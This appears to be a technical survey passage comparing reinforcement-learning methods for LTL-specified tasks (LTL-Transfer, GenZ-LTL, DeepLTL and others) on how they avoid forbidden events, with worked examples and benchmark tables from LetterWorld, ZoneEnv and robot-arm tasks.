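In the small map that Liu and colleagues draw for the axe example, a safe route leads around the wood to the axe and back. The agent would refuse the task even if its policy for the axe happened to take that route, because the two conditions depend only on formulas, and "no axe" permits wood whether or not there is any on the path. On a map with 361 cells and a few objects of each type, many paths must avoid the forbidden objects by chance, but the agent can't use them.

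LTL-Transfer already runs each policy from every position to produce f(s), but it records only which edge triggers at the end. If it also recorded the objects the agent touched on the way, the agent could accept the axe option wherever the recorded path contains no wood (author's own suggestion). This would take little extra computation, and the check would be exact on a deterministic map. It wouldn't help where the path does cross wood, since going around it takes a policy that has learned to do so.

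Better training tasks could also reduce the number of refusals. The agent could learn nine policies, one for each type of object, each trained to reach its object without touching the other eight. Each option's self-loop guard would be "no object at all", and its exit guard would be "this object and nothing else". In all the task types above, an empty cell leaves the automaton in its current state, so these nine options would pass the Constrained condition for every edge that a single object can trigger. The agent would take longer routes than necessary, and it would have no option for reaching the axe if every path there touched another object (author's own suggestion).

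The choice of condition affects when the agent gives up. In the tests on mixed tasks, failures under the Constrained condition mostly came from automata with no remaining path to the accepting state, so the agent never started. Under the Relaxed condition, most failures came from running out of options, which can also happen halfway through a task. The Relaxed condition solved more tasks, but success rate doesn't distinguish between these failures, and for a kitchen robot, a task left half done may be worse than one never started.

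### Does the guarantee survive chance?

Liu and colleagues state that if their algorithm reports success, the run has satisfied the task. This holds even when moves have random effects, because the agent reports success only after the automaton reaches its accepting state.

An option whose guards match can still lead to a violation when its outcomes are random. On a deterministic map, one run from each position shows exactly what a policy will do. If the floors are slippery, an agent following a policy that normally reaches the axe may slide onto the wood in one run out of ten. The guards still match, because both conditions depend only on e₁ and e₂, and the slip is a third way for the option to end. The agent sees f(s) = 0.9 and, if no other option scores higher, runs this one and fails permanently in 10 per cent of cases (author's own example).

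LPOPL's training doesn't rule out such slips, because it produces policies that take a shorter route at some risk. The guard e₁ then defines which events end the option, but not how often they happen.

A minimum value for f(s) would limit the risk, but f(s) is an estimate. If 100 runs from a position all end at the axe, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence (author's calculation). The risks also add up over a task. DiRL's planner allows for this when it chooses a path, but LTL-Transfer considers only the next option, so it may choose a safe first option that leads to a dangerous second one.

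## Can one policy be told which hazards to avoid?

A single policy can be told which hazards to avoid if it was trained on many different prohibitions and penalized for breaking them. LTL-Transfer rejects a task when none of its stored options has a suitable guard. The alternative is to train one policy that receives a target and an avoid set along with its observation of the environment. Whenever the automaton changes state, the agent gives the policy the target and avoid set for the new state.

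*One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) builds a method called GenZ-LTL on this idea. The method trains a policy on one random pair at a time and gives it complete tasks only after training.

### From an automaton state to a pair

GenZ-LTL translates the task into a Büchi automaton, which accepts an infinite run that visits an accepting state infinitely often. The automaton can therefore also express tasks without an end, such as "keep visiting blue and green, and never touch yellow". In the coffee task, the accepting state is "done", which has a self-loop on every label, so a run that has delivered the coffee stays in that state forever.

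Drawn on the automaton, a successful run looks like a lasso: a path that leads into a cycle with an accepting state on it. GenZ-LTL searches for all the lassos that start in the current state and sorts the labels accordingly:

- a label is a possible target if it triggers the next edge of a lasso
- a label goes into the avoid set if it moves the automaton to a different state that is on no lasso
- a label that leaves the automaton where it is goes into neither

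On the office grid, where each cell produces at most one event, the coffee task gives these pairs (author's own derivation):

| Automaton state | Target | Avoid set |
|---|---|---|
| u0 (no coffee yet) | coffee | decoration |
| u1 (has coffee) | office | decoration |

Unlike u0's self-loop guard, the pair keeps the prohibition apart from the goal.

It also handles the mail correctly. The coffee-and-mail task starts with two pairs, one with coffee as its target and one with mail, and both avoid only decorations. Picking up the mail on the way to the coffee is not a hazard, because it leads to a state on another lasso. HRM's coffee option, by contrast, loses its bonus for picking up the mail.

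The rule identifies hazards from the automaton's edges, so the edge into the sink has to exist. Some translations omit the sink and treat a label without an edge as a failure. The avoid set for u0 would then be empty (author's own derivation). GenZ-LTL's low violation rates suggest that its code doesn't have this problem, but a new implementation needs to complete the automaton before applying the rule.

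### Marking the map instead of naming the hazard

The office grid has eight events. Each can be a target, and any subset of the other seven can be the avoid set, which makes 1,024 pairs of target and avoid set. Twelve events would make 24,576 (author's own count). A policy that receives the pair as a list of names has to learn what each named event looks like in its observation, and then how to behave under each combination.

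Guo and colleagues skip most of this work by changing the observation. On a grid, they mark each cell as "reach", "avoid" or "neutral" according to the current pair. In u0, the coffee cells are marked "reach" and the decorations "avoid". Once the agent has coffee, the coffee cells become "neutral" and the office cell becomes "reach". The policy learns only to get to "reach" cells without stepping on "avoid" cells, regardless of what those cells contain.

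The same idea applies to a robot with distance sensors. Suppose it has one set of readings for each colour of zone. The policy receives the readings for the target colour and a second set that gives the distance in each direction to the nearest zone of any forbidden colour.

The policy then needs no new training to avoid new hazards. Guo and colleagues tested it on tasks with three pairs in a row, adding colours it had never seen. With four colours, it succeeded in 96 per cent of runs and violated the task in 2 per cent. With ten, it succeeded in 93 per cent and again violated the task in 2 per cent.

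The method needs observations that can be separated by event, and someone has to write the code that merges them. It doesn't work for every hazard. In a warehouse environment described in *Jaxolotl*, a task can forbid the event "carrying a crate", but this is a condition of the robot rather than a place, so there is no cell to mark.

### Avoidance as a constraint

During training the policy earns a reward of 1 for reaching its target and 0 otherwise. A separate safety signal h is 1 if the current label is in the avoid set and −1 if it isn't. Touching a hazard ends the episode. The method learns two values for each state s:

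V_r(s) = the expected discounted reward from s onwards

V_h(s) = the largest h that the agent meets from s onwards

Touching a hazard once makes V_h equal 1, however much reward the agent collects, because V_h is not a sum. In every state from which the policy can keep V_h at or below 0, it should do so while maximising V_r. In all other states, it should ignore the target and make V_h as small as it can.

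In the layout where a decoration sits on the four-step line to the coffee and a clear detour takes eight steps, V_h is 1 for the line and −1 for the detour, so the agent may take only the detour. If the decoration blocked the only path, the agent would not fetch the coffee, whereas an option in the Logical Options Framework would cross the decoration.

The agent doesn't know in advance which states have a safe way on. Guo and colleagues therefore train a further network that outputs a weight λ(s), and the policy maximises, roughly,

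(gain in reward) − λ(s) · (amount by which it breaks the constraint)

The weight grows in states where the policy violates the constraint and shrinks towards 0 where the policy satisfies it. Mathematically this is still a penalty, but training sets its size separately for each state and pair, whereas HRM's designer has to choose a single r⁻ in advance.

On a deterministic map, the constraint doesn't change which route is best, because ending the episode at the decoration is already enough of a deterrent. But the constraint can make hazard avoidance easier to learn. The reward lost by hitting a hazard shrinks as the coffee gets farther away, whereas V_h jumps from −1 to 1 wherever the coffee is, even if there is none (author's own reasoning).

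When a state has several pairs, the agent picks the one with the highest V_r − λ · V_h. If it hasn't reached the target after somewhat more steps than any pair needed at the end of training, it tries another pair. In one test, the robot had to reach either a magenta zone or an overlap of blue and green without touching yellow first, but blue and green didn't overlap. The other methods usually got stuck looking for the overlap, while GenZ-LTL switched to magenta. Switching is safe because both pairs have the same avoid set, so the failed attempt hasn't violated the second pair's avoid condition.

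### What the constraint permits when moves can go wrong

Guo and colleagues call the avoid set a hard constraint and describe V_h as the worst case. If "worst case" also includes unlucky chance outcomes, a corridor where the agent has a 10 per cent chance of breaking a vase has a V_h of 1, and the constraint rules it out.

But the printed algorithm fits V_h to observed runs by least squares, which gives an average. If the policy touches the hazard with probability p, that average is

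V_h = p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−1) = 2p − 1

This is at or below 0 whenever p is at most 50 per cent. For the corridor it is −0.8, so the constraint is satisfied and the weight λ can fall to 0. The only remaining limit on the policy is the reward it would lose, which, as in HRM, permits any risk below 1 − γᵈ to save d steps. With γ = 0.998, the value Guo and colleagues use for their robot, this threshold is 0.8 per cent to save four steps and 18 per cent to save 100.

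A small change would tighten the limit. If the safety signal were −0.01 instead of −1 on safe steps, the average would stay at or below 0 only while p was under about 1 per cent. (The derivation and the suggestion are the author's own.)

The published experiments don't test this. Guo and colleagues describe no random slips in their environments, and they switched off the policy's own randomness during evaluation.

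### Policies that see the rest of the task

Other methods also train a single policy for many tasks but give it more information. LTL2Action, by Vaezipoor and colleagues, gives it the whole remaining formula, which LTL progression updates after every step. As *Jaxolotl* describes it, a graph neural network processes the formula as a tree. Information moves from the leaves towards the root, one level per round, and the policy receives only what reaches the root, so it gets no information about a prohibition nested too deeply. Progression reduces this problem by removing the outer layers of the formula as the agent completes them. In the coffee task, the prohibition that currently applies is always two levels below the root (author's own derivation).

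DeepLTL, which Jackermeier and Abate introduced in 2025, receives a sequence of pairs that leads all the way to success. For the coffee task this is

(reach coffee, avoid decoration), (reach office, avoid decoration)

and after the coffee only the second pair is left. A recurrent network reads the sequence from back to front and finishes with the current pair. DeepLTL trains on random sequences that get longer as it improves, and receives a negative reward for a violation.

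Two methods from 2026 give the policy the guard in a different form. StructLTL, also from Jackermeier's group, replaces sets of labels with Boolean formulas. With eight events that can occur together, 128 different labels lead from u0 to the sink. DeepLTL's avoid set would have to list them all, while StructLTL's avoid formula is "decoration" (author's own example). SemLTL, the method in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, describes each automaton state by a list of numbers computed from the formulas attached to it. States that mean the same thing get the same numbers, even in different tasks. The policy loses reward when it enters a sink, which encourages it to learn from those numbers what to avoid.

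GCRL-LTL, an older method, trains its policy only to reach single events, without the guard. At test time, when the agent is close to a forbidden event, the method blocks the action the policy would take to reach it. For instance, if the agent is one cell away from a decoration, the method blocks the step onto it. This requires a fixed list of actions, so a robot with continuous controls is limited to a coarser set.

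### GenZ-LTL's results

Guo and colleagues compared these approaches (apart from the 2026 methods) on 16 tasks. Half were in LetterWorld, a 7-by-7 grid where twelve letters each appear twice, and half were in ZoneEnv, where a robot drives among coloured zones. They trained each method five times and ran each trained policy 100 times per task. GenZ-LTL's average success rate over each group of four tasks was 95 to 99 per cent, compared with 82 to 94 per cent for the best of the other methods.

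They also report how many runs violated the task, so broken guards can be told apart from unfinished tasks. But seven of the 16 tasks cannot fail for good. In "eventually reach a, and from there avoid b until c", an agent that touches b too early can return to a and start again. The table averages the other nine, four in LetterWorld and five in ZoneEnv. (The selection and the averages are the author's own.)

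| Method | LetterWorld: success | LetterWorld: violation | ZoneEnv: success | ZoneEnv: violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 48% | 27% | 47% | 23% |
| RAD-embeddings | 81% | 11% | 87% | 4% |
| DeepLTL | 80% | 2% | 89% | 6% |
| GenZ-LTL | 96% | 0% | 98% | 1% |

RAD-embeddings gives its policy a learned summary of the task's automaton. The table omits GCRL-LTL, whose violation rates reach 15 per cent even on tasks that no run can violate, so its count must include something other than violations.

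DeepLTL fails differently in the two environments. In LetterWorld it fails in a fifth of runs but breaks the guard in only 2 per cent; most of the failed runs simply don't finish the task. In ZoneEnv about half of its failures are violations. LTL2Action breaks the guard often in both environments. On one ZoneEnv task with three nested prohibitions, LTL2Action violated the task in 49 per cent of runs and succeeded in 8 per cent, while DeepLTL violated it in 12 per cent and succeeded in 78 per cent.

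In tests on tasks without an end, episodes ran ten times as long as in training. GenZ-LTL touched a forbidden zone in 3 to 7 per cent of ZoneEnv runs, and DeepLTL in 13 to 39 per cent. In LetterWorld, GenZ-LTL had no violations.

In one experiment, the forbidden zone was always between the robot and its target, which made it harder to avoid. GenZ-LTL again had fewer violations than DeepLTL. A version of GenZ-LTL without the simplified observation had more violations than the full version but fewer than DeepLTL, which suggests that the constraint and the simplified observation each contribute. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint, because DeepLTL also differs in its training and inputs.

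### When the next guard comes too late

A policy that sees one pair at a time can complete it in a place from which the next pair is impossible. Suppose a task allows the agent to step on decorations until it has coffee, and forbids it from then on. Coffee machine A is four steps away but surrounded by decorations. Machine B is six steps away in the open, with the office five clear steps beyond it. (The example is the author's own.)

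The first pair is "reach coffee, avoid nothing". GenZ-LTL's policy walks across the decorations to machine A because that is the nearest coffee. The pair then changes to "reach office, avoid decoration", and every way out is forbidden. A policy that has learned the constraint well will stand at machine A until time runs out. The run counts as unfinished, not as a violation, so this kind of mistake can occur even when the violation rate is zero. DeepLTL receives both pairs at the start and can learn to go to machine B.

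The same limitation can make an agent violate the guard if it can't stop at once. A robot may race into the coffee zone when there is a decoration just past the zone. While the first pair applies, the decoration is neutral, so the simplified observation leaves it out. By the time the second pair marks it as a hazard, the robot is already sliding into it. HRM's options are short-sighted in the same way, but they could at least learn where the decorations are.

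GenZ-LTL's training carries a little information from one pair to the next, because the printed algorithm adds up rewards to the end of the episode and starts each pair where the last one ended. It draws the next pair at random, leaving out any that the agent's position already violates. So the policy can learn that some positions are poor starting points on average, but not that a given position is hopeless for the particular pair that comes next (author's own derivation).

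Guo and colleagues accept that their method, GenZ-LTL, is short-sighted, but argue that looking ahead has drawbacks too. A policy trained on sequences up to a certain length may perform badly on longer ones, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. The agent may also not be able to see later targets yet. When they hid half of the environment, GenZ-LTL had more successes and fewer violations than DeepLTL. However, their layouts make short-sightedness less of a problem, because the zones are scattered over open ground and the robot nearly always has a safe way on from wherever it stops.

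### Options that know what comes next

An earlier approach keeps the separate options but gives each one information about what will follow. *Generalizing LTL Instructions via Future Dependent Options* (Xu and Fekri, 2022) starts with a grid where the agent must collect wood, then a diamond, then an axe, and loses 0.1 per move. Wood is available in two places, and an ordinary option goes to the nearer one, even though going to the other makes the whole trip shorter. If the agent had only 12 steps, going to the nearer wood would make the task impossible.

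In their method, the wood option receives the list "diamond, axe" as an extra input. A second network learns V(s; ξ), the discounted reward the agent can expect from state s with the list ξ still to complete. When the option reaches wood, its target value comes from V at that spot. Unlike in HRM, a coffee machine would therefore be worth less if the rest of the task is hard from there.

The method estimates V from the total reward of whole runs, so a late success quickly affects the estimates for early options. It also learns from failed runs by relabelling them as successes at whatever they did achieve. For a new task, the agent lists the sequences that would satisfy the formula and picks the one with the highest predicted value. A sequence that can't be completed should have a very low value.

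Xu and Fekri use LTL progression to predict which events would make the formula false, and the agent has to avoid those events. For the coffee task, this gives the same avoid set as GenZ-LTL (author's own derivation).

In the wood example, ξ contains only targets, which is enough to choose the better wood. It would not be enough at the two coffee machines above, where the right choice also depends on whether decorations will be forbidden on the next leg. The next target is "office" whether or not the agent may cross decorations to get there, so ξ would also have to include future avoid sets, as DeepLTL's list does (author's own reasoning).

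### An independent comparison

The two papers that introduced DeepLTL and GenZ-LTL each come from the method's own inventors. *Jaxolotl*, from September 2026, reimplements six methods in one framework and tests them under the same conditions, with ten training runs per method and 512 episodes per task. Its authors include the inventors of DeepLTL, so they had no motive to flatter GenZ-LTL. These are the average success rates on tasks with an end:

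| Method | LetterWorld | ZoneEnv | Robot arm | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 42% | 43% | 4% | 34% |
| GCRL-LTL | 94% | 93% | 55% | not applicable |
| DeepLTL | 87% | 92% | 51% | 80% |
| SemLTL | 79% | 83% | 51% | 83% |
| StructLTL | 90% | 95% | 94% | 96% |
| GenZ-LTL, full observation | 93% | 96% | 45% | 84% |
| GenZ-LTL, simplified observation | 99% | 100% | 100% | not applicable |

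The robot arm has to touch coloured spheres with its gripper. GenZ-LTL needs the simplified observation to do well on this task. With the constraint alone, it succeeds 45 per cent of the time, slightly less often than DeepLTL.

The main tables give success rates and no violation rates. But some of the tasks forbid something and others don't, so comparing them shows roughly what a prohibition costs each method:

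| Task | DeepLTL | GCRL-LTL | GenZ-LTL, full | GenZ-LTL, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight letters in order, nothing forbidden | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Six letters in order, one other letter forbidden | 79% | 97% | 89% | 100% |
| Arm: eight spheres in order, nothing forbidden | 58% | 47% | 31% | 100% |
| Arm: four spheres in order, two others forbidden | 25% | 43% | 32% | 100% |

DeepLTL does worse on the shorter task in both environments, so the prohibition must make that task harder. LetterWorld's layouts always leave a letter-free path to every cell, so a safe route existed. The success rates don't show whether DeepLTL failed by touching the forbidden letter or by running out of time. The arm's results vary widely between training runs, so LetterWorld is the stronger evidence.

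LTL2Action falls further, from 90 per cent on the eight letters to 1 per cent on the six. This may be due more to the task's wording than to its hazards. The second task uses the operator "always", which may never have appeared in LTL2Action's training, where the sampled formulas were about reaching some events while avoiding others. The methods that read an automaton don't have this difficulty, because the forbidden letter appears in every avoid set.

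One nested task appears in both papers: avoid a until b, then c until d, then e until f. Guo and colleagues measured a success rate of 81 per cent for DeepLTL and 96 per cent for GenZ-LTL. In the new benchmark the rates are 95 and 99 per cent, so DeepLTL trails by 4 points instead of 15. Part of the difference between the papers' results may come from the policy's randomness, which Guo and colleagues switched off. They found that leaving it on raises both DeepLTL's success rate and its violation rate in LetterWorld.

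*Jaxolotl* also tests short-sightedness. In one environment, the agent first steps onto one of two one-way conveyor belts. Both lead past the same early targets, but the last target is in only one of the two rooms at the end. GenZ-LTL and GCRL-LTL succeeded half the time, as they would if they always took the same belt. The methods that are given the whole task generally kept high success rates with up to 32 targets. In a harder version, where the agent had to find the belts first, they too got much worse as the number of targets grew.

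This test involves no prohibition, so it shows a lost target, not a broken guard. A variant of ZoneEnv comes closer to testing hazard avoidance. When the robot enters a purple zone, all green zones vanish for the rest of the episode. If the task needs green later, purple is in practice a hazard, but the formula doesn't forbid it, and the automaton doesn't move to a sink when the robot enters. Purple is therefore missing from the avoid set, and the policy has to learn of the danger from experience. StructLTL succeeded in 92.7 per cent of runs and DeepLTL in 83.6, compared with 70.0 for GenZ-LTL and 66.9 for GCRL-LTL. SemLTL succeeded in only 67.5 per cent, even though it has access to the whole task.

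More events make this harder. When the researchers added colours to the robot arm's training, every method except GenZ-LTL with the simplified observation got worse. Of the methods that got worse, StructLTL held up best, but its performance fell sharply beyond nine colours. GenZ-LTL with the full observation had lost most of its success by eleven colours, even though it still handled only one pair at a time. It struggled to recognise which of the many spheres in view the avoid set referred to.
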